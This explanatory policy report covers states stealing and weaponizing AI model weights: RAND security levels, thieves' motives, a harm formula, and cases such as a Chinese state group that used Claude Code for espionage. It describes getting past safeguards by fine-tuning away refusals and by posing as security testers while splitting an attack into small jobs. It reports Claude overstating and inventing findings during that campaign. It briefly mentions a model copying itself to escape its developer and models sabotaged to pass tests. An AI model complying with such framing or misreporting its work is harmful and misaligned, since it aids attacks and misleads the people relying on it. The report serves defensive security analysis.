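# State Weaponization of Stolen AI Models as a Security Goal

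## Model weights, state attackers and security levels

State weaponization of a stolen AI model is a state's use of a copied model to harm others through cyber operations, weapons programs, military planning, influence campaigns or surveillance. Preventing it is one reason for an AI developer to guard its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Other reasons are that criminals could misuse a copy and that a rival state could use one to catch up in AI. The thief in the case of state weaponization is an intelligence service, which can mount targeted, well-funded operations that may combine hacking with recruited insiders and physical access.

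Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defines two matching scales, one for attackers and one for defenses.

### What a thief gets and what stays behind

A trained language model consists of an architecture, which is a sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those operations. Training adjusts the weights on a vast amount of text until the model predicts that text well. To run the model, a computer turns a user's request into numbers, carries out the operations and turns the result back into text. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, so running a copy requires suitable chips with a lot of memory, but on such chips the copy works as well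 as the original, no matter who owns them.

Making the weights is the expensive part of developing a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and the work of gathering data and refining methods. According to RAND, the thief would still need the model's architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which then cost less than half a US cent for about 750 words. These prices are for an earlier generation of models, but RAND still sees the same asymmetry between making weights and using stolen ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, says that a stolen weight file gives "immediate,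 deployable capability". A stolen training recipe, by contrast, only helps someone who has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

Stealing a commercial model's weights separates the model from some of its safeguards. The filters that screen requests and answers run on the developer's servers, outside the model. So do the account checks that establish who a customer is, and the monitoring that lets staff spot abuse and close an account. None of these safeguards apply when a thief runs the weights elsewhere, and the developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or switch it off.

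Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights. The developer trains the model further on examples of dangerous requests that it should decline, and a stolen copy keeps the resulting tendency to refuse. Many safeguards are stored in the weights in this way (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026). But whoever steals the model can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists this among the consequences of theft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that thieves could remove a model's safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can do the same. A developer therefore has to plan as if a state with a copy has the model without its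 safeguards.

### Five attacker classes and five security levels

RAND sorts attacks by the attacker's resources into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class covers operations roughly up to the strength of a described team. The class names are only illustrations, and where a name conflicts with its description, the description governs. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, use the same numbering, so a system at SL3 can withstand OC3 attackers.

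| Attacker class | Team and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart these |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of these |
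| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive resources | SL3: can likely thwart these |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most of these |
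| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these |

The wording in the last column is weaker for SL5. RAND says what a system at each of the first four levels can "likely" do, but says only that someone could plausibly make such a claim about an SL5 system.

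Each level also has a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND's experts considered the minimum for reaching it and includes every measure from the levels below. RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a compliance standard, and a company might reach the same protection with somewhat different measures.

### The step from SL3 to SL4 and SL5

Security levels up to SL3 defend against criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled staff, and SL4 adds intelligence services. The attacker's maximum budget also rises tenfold, but the change in the kind of attacker matters more. An OC4 team includes people trained in recruiting human sources and in physical operations, is legally protected at home, and can use the state's power to intercept communications. Such operations are also routine, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 of them a year.

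The budget ceiling for OC5 is a hundred times that for OC4, and RAND reserves the class for the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. According to a figure RAND quotes, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. An operation at the OC4 ceiling would have cost less than 0.3 percent of that sum, while one at the OC5 ceiling would have cost more than a quarter of it, though spread over several years.

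The classes describe operations, not organizations. The same intelligence service works at OC4 against an ordinary target and at OC5 against one of the few things its government wants most. A developer therefore can't decide between SL4 and SL5 just by identifying the country it fears. The choice depends on how much that country would want this particular model, which depends on what the model would do for it.

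The defenses also change in kind. At SL3, a developer mainly reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them use software that makes the weights hard to copy, and sets up two independent layers of security. At SL4, the developer builds protection into hardware at critical points instead of relying on software alone. RAND asks for confidential computing, in which the chip shields data from the rest of the machine even while processing it. It also asks for four independent layers, because a state may hold many zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and any single layer may already have a flaw. At SL5, RAND asks for eight layers and for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material. The weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve users.

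In 2024, RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." The main difficulty is protecting the copies of a model that serve users. A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that existing products and standard practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several US intelligence agencies and other organizations with much longer experience of such attackers have suffered severe breaches. RAND did not call SL5 impossible in principle. It left out measures that would need novel research. The remaining measures needed development work, some of which was likely to take years and require help from the national security community. For example, SL5 still needed a device that could run a model for users while keeping the weights locked inside.

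A developer avoids part of this difficulty by keeping a model for internal use, because it doesn't have to serve the model to customers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* judges that stealing such a model is likely no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they split on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The published benchmarks are a compromise between these views, so those for SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed estimates of what security at those levels would require. RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign service working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to use its powers against companies at home would find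 its weights much harder to protect.

### Where companies stand

Little is public about which security levels AI companies meet. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. The article relays another report, and a rating below SL3 does not show whether a company missed the level by a few measures or by many. If the claim is right, two of the leading developers fall short of the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders, and protection against intelligence services starts only at the next level.

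Progress on the upper levels also looks slow when judged by specialists' priorities. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research what AI security needed most. Among the top ten priorities, confidential computing for weights ranked fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold them ranked eighth. RAND had called for the first of these at SL4, and for something very like the second at SL5, two years earlier. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which suggests that the specialists did not expect companies' own defenses to be enough. Several of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the paper's recommendations could bring the firm business. This calls for some caution about the ranking but gives little reason to doubt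 that the hardware is unfinished.

### Capability thresholds and uplift

RAND's scale measures how well a model is protected. To decide how much protection a model needs, developers use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Several companies have written such thresholds into their policies. A typical example is the ability to help novices develop biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, multiple companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing before release, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

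Uplift is the increase in what someone can do with a model over what they could do without it. Suppose ten novices attempt a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and two succeed. Ten similar novices also have the model, and five succeed. The uplift is three successes in ten. If ten experienced virologists would all have succeeded without the model, their uplift on this task is zero. Uplift therefore depends on the user as much as on the model. Many thresholds are written with novices in mind, but a test on novices cannot by itself show how much the same model would help a state laboratory.

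### The public record of theft

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by anyone as of December 2025. Two general news searches on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed theft from a frontier developer since then.

Weights have also leaked to the public. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in early 2024. These leaks show that developers can lose control of weights, but not whether intelligence services have tried to take them. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of a different practice,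 distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires no copy of the weights.

The nearest case from 2026 is Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October. The first exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨亮, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, describes the model files as unfinished weights. Investigators traced the first breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). As far as anyone has established, this was not a state operation, and no frontier developer lost its own model. But the case shows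 that hosting companies also hold weights, and a model's owner does not control their security.

A lack of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence against state theft than it seems. Criminals tend to sell what they steal or demand a ransom, and either can expose the theft, whereas an intelligence service gains by keeping quiet. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

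## Three reasons to guard weights, and what sets state weaponization apart

Most accounts of weight theft describe two kinds of harm, a rival country catching up in AI and someone misusing the model. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could erase years of a country's technological advantage, and also that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and spread the result. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* similarly distinguishes thieves who use a copy for their own AI research from thieves who use it for large-scale misuse. A state that attacks power grids with a stolen model doesn't fit neatly into either category. It misuses the model, but with an intelligence service's resources, and it may not be competing with anyone in AI.

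A developer has three goals if it divides misuse by who commits it. Preventing non-state misuse means keeping a model from criminals, terrorists and individuals who would cause serious harm with it. Denying a lead means keeping a rival state from stealing a model to close the gap in general AI capability. Preventing state weaponization means keeping a state from using a stolen copy to harm others.

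| | Preventing non-state misuse | Denying a lead | Preventing state weaponization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the thief is | Criminals, terrorists, or an insider who leaks the weights | A state that competes in AI | Any state able to steal a copy or buy one |
| What the thief does with the copy | Commits fraud, hacks, seeks help with a biological weapon | Speeds up AI research, builds cheaper models and products | Hacks, develops weapons, plans military operations, spreads propaganda, watches people |
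| Who suffers | The public in any country, including the thief's own | The developer and its home country | Whomever the state targets |
| How soon | Once the copy runs, though a weapon also takes laboratory work | Months or years later, when the rival's own AI has improved | Once operators can use the copy for hacking, later for weapons |
| What would make the theft harmless | Equally capable models are already free to download | The rival's models are already as good, or the copy does not help it build better ones | The state already has AI that is as useful for the hostile task, or its targets can withstand the attack |

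State weaponization is harm that comes from a state running the stolen model, and it could happen even if the theft did nothing to improve the state's own AI or its companies' sales. Harm that depends on those gains belongs to a different category, the loss of the developer's country's lead. Weaponization differs from non-state misuse in who directs the use. An intelligence service that uses the model to rob foreign banks and fund its government is weaponizing it, even though a criminal gang might do the same thing.

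A lost lead can also end in violence. A rival that uses a stolen model to speed up its research might have better weapons in five years. But those weapons would come from the rival's own improved AI, and the developer's country would have had five years to respond. In state weaponization, the rival uses the stolen model itself to cause harm, without that delay.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) makes a closely related argument about the models China builds for itself. Daniel Remler, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to judge Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how far it trails American AI. In his view, a system that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States even if an American system is better. He writes that policy based on rankings breeds complacency when the lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.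 Remler is not writing about theft, but his reasoning applies equally to a stolen model, which could be used to attack a country that still leads in AI.

The goals also differ in whether governments can pursue them together. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* points out that the United States and China share an interest in stopping AI-enabled attacks by non-state groups, because such attacks could hit either country. They have no such shared interest in denying each other a lead, and neither is likely to give up hostile uses of AI voluntarily. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a voluntary halt at dangerous capabilities would fail because militaries want exactly those capabilities.

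### Motives for stealing a model

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post by Dave Banerjee, gives the broadest list of motives. Banerjee dictated it in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it is better evidence of the range of possible motives than of how states weigh them. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article by Covino and Delaney in The Cipher Brief, covers fewer motives in more detail and deals only with China. It is about internal models, which developers use in-house before releasing them, if they release them at all.

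| Motive | Who raises it | Goal it falls under |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the public access to the model | Banerjee, who thinks it weak | Denying a lead, since the loss is commercial |
| Learning how the developer trains models | Banerjee, who thinks it weak | Denying a lead |
| Selling the weights to another state | Banerjee, who thinks it weak | Depends on what the buyer does |
| Speeding up AI research with an unreleased model | Banerjee; The Cipher Brief | Denying a lead |
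| Distilling the model into cheaper ones that undercut American companies | The Cipher Brief | Denying a lead |
| Strengthening military and cyber operations | The Cipher Brief | Preventing state weaponization |
| Removing safeguards for surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development | Banerjee | Preventing state weaponization or non-state misuse, depending on the thief |
| Publishing the weights out of conviction | Banerjee, who thinks it unlikely for states | Preventing non-state misuse |

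Two more entries fall outside all three goals. Banerjee includes a model that copies itself to escape its developer's control, which involves no outside thief. The Cipher Brief article also warns of sabotage, in which an attacker tampers with a model during training so that it passes its tests but misbehaves later. The attacker needs access to the developer's systems but doesn't need to steal a copy of the model.

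Banerjee doubts that a state could profit from selling access to a stolen model. He gives the example of Russia, which lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Even if the stolen model were unreleased and better value than anything on the market, he expects the developer would release its own best model and win the customers back. This argument is weaker for Chinese companies, which according to Remler already price their models to undercut American ones. The Cipher Brief article suggests that these companies could also distill a stolen model into a small one that takes less compute to run, and so get around US limits on their chip supply.

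Banerjee thinks a thief would also learn little about training methods from stolen weights, because they reveal the model's architecture and not much else. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since the thief might extract trade secrets by asking it questions. He also suspects that anyone who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets already.

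Banerjee is similarly skeptical about selling the weights to another state, although he thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen frontier model adds little, and the buyer would have the same trouble making money or learning from it. He assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would buy, which makes sense if buyers want to catch up in AI. But a government could use the weights to break into foreign networks without joining that race, so there may be more buyers than he assumes.

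Banerjee takes more seriously the motive of stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If a model made its developer's research five times as fast, a thief could use it to speed up its own research in the same way, and a lagging country might leap ahead. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that a country that waits for each public release before stealing the model will always be months behind, so reaching the frontier by theft requires stealing internal models. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model without this research benefit may be less worth stealing, partly because a thief might get only one chance before developers tighten their security.

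That judgment fits a thief who wants to catch up in AI better than it fits a hacker. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* says that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that these models may be well ahead of public ones in cybersecurity and biotechnology as well as AI research. An intelligence service with a copy could spend those months looking for software flaws while most defenders still had weaker tools.

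The Cipher Brief article argues that China would weaponize stolen models because its military already uses American open-weight models and its hackers already target American critical infrastructure. A model could help those hackers find zero-days or write malware that evades detection. This is reasonable evidence that China would put a stolen model to hostile use, but weaker evidence that the theft would make much difference, since the Chinese military can use free models instead.

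A thief who wants to avoid detection is also safer using stolen weights quietly, in hacking or weapons research, than selling access to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves are free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers to be careful, but states still face some pressure. Banerjee thinks they would avoid publishing stolen weights because exposure would harm them diplomatically. A developer could also train a secret passphrase into its model and use it to recognize a copy that a thief put online, but this wouldn't work on a copy that runs only on an intelligence service's own machines.

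### Testing the distinction on three thefts

If a rival's models are already almost as good as the best American ones, the United States has almost no lead to lose when that rival steals a model for hacking. Experts disagree about whether China has reached this point. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that Stanford University's AI Index found the US advantage in quality largely erased, while David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months.

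The theft can still do harm, because countries can be close in general capability and far apart in hacking. In Remler's comparison, leading Chinese models scored about 50 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of hard software engineering problems, and leading American models scored just over 55. The difference was larger on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, where Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 needed human guidance for complex attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete nontrivial tasks alone. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Remler thought Chinese systems could reach GPT-5's level in hacking during 2026. Under the goal of preventing weaponization, the theft is harmless only if the rival already has something as good for hacking as the stolen model.

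Now suppose the thief is a poor or sanctioned state with almost no AI industry. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that hackers linked to Iran and North Korea, as well as China and Russia, have used advanced AI agents in their operations, so these states have people who know how to use a model. A stolen copy would not make North Korea a competitor of OpenAI, and a developer that cared only about its country's lead could ignore the theft. But North Korea could still use the model to hack companies and hospitals.

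Such a state would need chips to run the copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites advice from the Chinese developer Moonshot to run its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 chips. That might be an obstacle for some sanctioned states, but training a leading model takes far more chips.

In a third theft, a rival uses the copy only to speed up its own AI research. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes an extreme version in which China steals a model that can do AI research by itself, automates its own research and wipes out the American lead. Aschenbrenner worries partly about safety, because he thinks a country with a lead of one or two years has time to make very powerful AI safe, while one with a lead of one or two months has to rush.

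Those harms are serious, but they differ from weaponization because they arise only if the stolen copy speeds up the rival's own research. A copy that was useless for research could still be excellent at breaking into networks.

### Which states and which abilities count

Denying rivals a lead concerns only the few countries that could plausibly reach the frontier, and American writers usually have China in mind. More countries matter for preventing weaponization, because any state that could get a copy of a model, run it and find a hostile use for it is a concern. War on the Rocks (2025) calls China America's main competitor in AI but warns that Russia's intelligence services could also steal secrets, and Situational Awareness adds Iran and North Korea.

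The longer list of states changes the value of imperfect security because these states differ in skill. In 2024, Aschenbrenner read Google DeepMind's 0-to-4 security scale as requiring level 3 against "the North Koreas of the world" and level 4 for even a chance against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Security that keeps out North Korea but not China fails if the goal is to deny China a lead. It is still worth paying for if the goal is to prevent weaponization, because one fewer hostile state has the model.

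A plan designed only for rivals and rogue actors can fail to cover pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues class "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors who must not get dangerous AI. But the security they recommend for weights is meant to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders. They think keeping out the most capable states is implausible, and would deter those states instead. This leaves unclear what would stop a pariah state's intelligence service, which may be a stronger attacker than a terrorist group and, by their account of rogue actors, too unpredictable to deter reliably.

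Weaponization is also a reason to guard models with specialized abilities, even if their general abilities are weak. A country's lead in AI depends on how capable its models are overall and how fast its research moves, so the theft of a model that excels only at finding software flaws would barely affect that lead. But that model might be the developer's most valuable one to a state that wants to break into networks.

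Which states count as rivals depends on where the developer is. Most of this literature comes from the United States and treats China as the rival, but for a Chinese developer the hostile intelligence service would be American. Remler's own example of how quickly an armed force can benefit from AI is the 2026 US campaign in Iran, in which Anthropic's Claude models reportedly assisted with targeting. *Sovereign by necessity?* considers those who depend on other people's models. It warns that they could lose access to closed models and recommends keeping lawfully obtained copies of open-weight ones.

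The three goals can be defined the same way from any of these viewpoints, but they don't matter equally to everyone. Only a country that is ahead has a lead to lose, while a developer in any country can hold a model that some state would like to weaponize. The American focus also leaves a gap in the evidence, because these writers examine China's motives at length but mention Russia, Iran and North Korea mostly in passing.

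### One copy, many uses

The main objection to separating the goals is that a thief can use the same stolen model for several purposes. A state that steals a model for research can immediately give it to its hackers too, and the developer can't know in advance what the thief wants. Even a state that starts with a single purpose may find another later, because it keeps the copy.

Remler gives good evidence for this. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, China's military, industrial firms and surveillance operators all quickly adopted it. He adds that economic growth, military modernization and surveillance in China draw on the same research, talent and computing power, and that no Chinese company is in a legal or political position to refuse the ruling party's requests. The security measures needed are also largely the same, because measures that keep an intelligence service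 away from the weights work regardless of what the service wanted them for.

The objection does mean that a developer can't relax just because it believes a particular state only wants to catch up. But the distinction between goals can still help developers decide which models to protect first. They have to choose because protection against states is scarce. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputes the assessments that put it and OpenAI at or just below SL3, because RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had said that its current safeguards don't cover state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

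*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes setting priorities through "differential security". A developer would list all the models it uses internally and ask, among other things, what a thief could do with each one. It would then protect the riskier models to a higher standard, enough to stop at least OC4 attackers. Likely candidates include versions without safeguards and versions with extra training in a dangerous field. Some of these may never be tested for dangerous capabilities, because the developer doesn't intend to release them.

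Which models most need guarding depends on the goal. To deny a rival a lead, the priority is a model that automates AI research, even if it is poor at hacking. To prevent non-state misuse, versions without safeguards need particular protection, because some criminals could not remove the safeguards themselves. An intelligence service could, so for preventing state weaponization, any extra capability a version has matters more than its lack of safeguards.

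Two OpenAI models for cybersecurity work illustrate the difference. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 Cyber for additional cyber capabilities and gave it fewer restrictions. A state would therefore gain more from stealing it than from stealing the ordinary GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive, and OpenAI did not intend it to be significantly more capable, so a state would gain about as much from stealing either.

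A leading developer's newest internal model may be ahead in AI research, hacking and biology at once, which would make it the top priority for every goal. The choice of goal matters more for specialized versions, older models and companies behind the frontier. A company in fifth place may have no lead that a rival would want to steal, but still hold a model that would help a sanctioned state's hackers more than anything they could download.

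## What a stolen copy gives a state that it lacked before

A state that steals a model already has other AI. Its hackers can open accounts under false names, download open-weight models or use models built by the state's own companies. So some of the harm they do with a stolen copy would have happened anyway, and the theft causes only the rest.

### Harm compared with the best alternative

The expected added harm of a theft is the chance that a state steals the model, times the chance that it puts the copy to hostile use, times the monthly harm with the stolen model minus the monthly harm with the best alternative, times the number of months until that alternative catches up. In symbols:

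*A* = *p* × *q* × (*S* − *B*) × *T*

Here *p* is the chance of theft and *q* is the chance of hostile use after a theft. *S* is the monthly harm with the stolen model, *B* is the monthly harm with the best alternative, and *T* is the number of months until the alternative is as useful as the stolen copy. The best alternative is the other AI that helps most with a given hostile task, so it can differ between hacking and propaganda.

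The numbers in this example are invented. A state has a 20 percent chance of stealing a model and, if it succeeds, a 50 percent chance of using it for attacks. It would do $50 million of damage a month with the stolen model, or $30 million with the best open-weight model. Open-weight models would take six months to catch up. The expected added harm from the theft is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million × 6, or $12 million. Ignoring the damage the state could do with an open-weight model would raise the estimate to $30 million.

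| Invented case | Extra damage per month | Months | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 million | 6 | $12 million |
| The lag halves | $20 million | 3 | $6 million |
| The lag halves and the alternative is also closer in ability | $10 million | 3 | $3 million |
| The original lag, but the state steals the model three months before release | $20 million | 9 | $18 million |

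Halving the lag halves the added harm if nothing else changes. But the monthly difference probably shrinks too, because a model three months behind is usually closer in ability than one six months behind. If it also halves, the added harm falls to a quarter. The result is therefore very sensitive to the lag, which outsiders can measure better than any other part of the formula. Nobody outside the intelligence services has good figures for *p* and *q*.

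The comparison also differs from ordinary uplift, which is the gain from using AI over working without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, uses uplift to judge how much AI helps hackers. Uplift overstates what a state gains by stealing Claude, because a state that failed to steal it would still use AI.

The formula's last term leaves out harm that continues after the alternative catches up. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model to get into a network in March may still be inside in December, when everyone has an equally good model. The fix is to count all the damage from that intrusion in the month when the state gained access, which increases *S* and leaves *T* unchanged.

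### Misused accounts

The cheapest alternative to stealing a model is to pay for access to it under a false identity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how far one group got with this approach. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

The group built its operation around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself). A human operator entered a target. The group's software then split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

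In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a target's systems, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and checking that it worked. A human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value. A human then spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

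The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations.

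Most of what the public knows about this campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see activity on its own service but not what else the group was doing. The choice of tool is still informative, because a Chinese state-sponsored group could have run a Chinese open-weight model in private but instead used an American service that kept records of its work. Perhaps the group thought Claude was better by enough to justify the exposure, or perhaps the operators found Claude Code convenient and didn't expect anyone to notice.

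Accounts have remained useful to state hackers since. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Hackers don't need their own accounts. Criminals described in the same report took a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

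The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. The company has an interest in saying so, and it can only count the misuse it finds. If the finding is right, a state that misuses an account gets a good model but not the best one, and the extra capability of the best model is part of what the state would gain by theft.

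### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has none of these drawbacks for a hacker, who can run it in private for as long as they like. The best public measurement of such a model's hacking ability is for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. A week later, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights, so any state can now run the model on its own machines.

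The agencies ran two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets toward a working exploit for each. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
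|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploits that let the attacker run any code | None | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The difference between 0 and 20 matters most for a spy agency, since an exploit that can run any code lets the attacker take over the machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the source for the GLM-5.2 result in the first row, suggests that Moonshot's reliance on distillation may explain the weakness. The agencies did not test this explanation, but they found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

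UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' external safeguards for the tests, so the results are a good guide to what a thief could do with those models, but not to what a paying customer could do. The tests also make every model look more capable than it would be against a real target, because the simulated network has no defenders, triggers no alarms and includes a deliberate way in. ExploitBench covers only one piece of software, so Kimi K3 might do better or worse on other targets.

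The testers express the gap in months by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concludes that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

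In the formula, shortening the lag from eight months (the middle of the older range) to five and a half would cut the added harm of a theft by almost a third, even if the monthly difference stayed the same. But the newer estimate may not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed, and AISI warns that its estimate cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Kimi K3, released three months later, was still far behind the best American models. The lag in exploit development may therefore be longer than the average lag in hacking. If so, a state that wanted a stolen model to write exploits would gain more than the average suggests.

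### Distillation and a state's own models

Chinese developers have also copied American models without stealing any weights. In an advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation. According to MeriTalk, the advisory describes billions of tokens (word fragments) taken from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation.

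Training one model on another's outputs is normal practice. Toner (2026) notes in testimony to the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies that distill competitors' models against those competitors' terms. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

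The added harm of theft depends largely on how much of a model's ability survives distillation. A White House memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), says distilled models "appear to match" American capabilities at a fraction of the cost, which leaves open whether they actually do. A company can only copy what the stronger model shows it. If Claude refuses to write an exploit, there is no answer to learn from, so distillation is likely to transfer general coding skill better than skill in attacks. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that was less capable overall.

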